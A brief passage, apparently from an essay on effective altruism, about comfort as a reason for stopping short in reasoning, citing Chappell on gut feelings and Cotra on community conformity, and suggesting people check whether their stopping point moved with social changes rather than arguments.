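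Comfort is the hardest reason to judge, because discomfort can be a sign of a real mistake. Chappell points out that gut feelings often contain information that is hard to put into a calculation. But they also depend on who people spend time with. Cotra says she tends to conform to her community's ideals, and people in parts of effective altruism routinely discuss ideas that would alarm most people. Someone who wants to know why they stopped could look at what has changed their stopping point in the past. If it moved when they changed jobs or friends, but not when they heard a better argument, they probably chose it for comfort.
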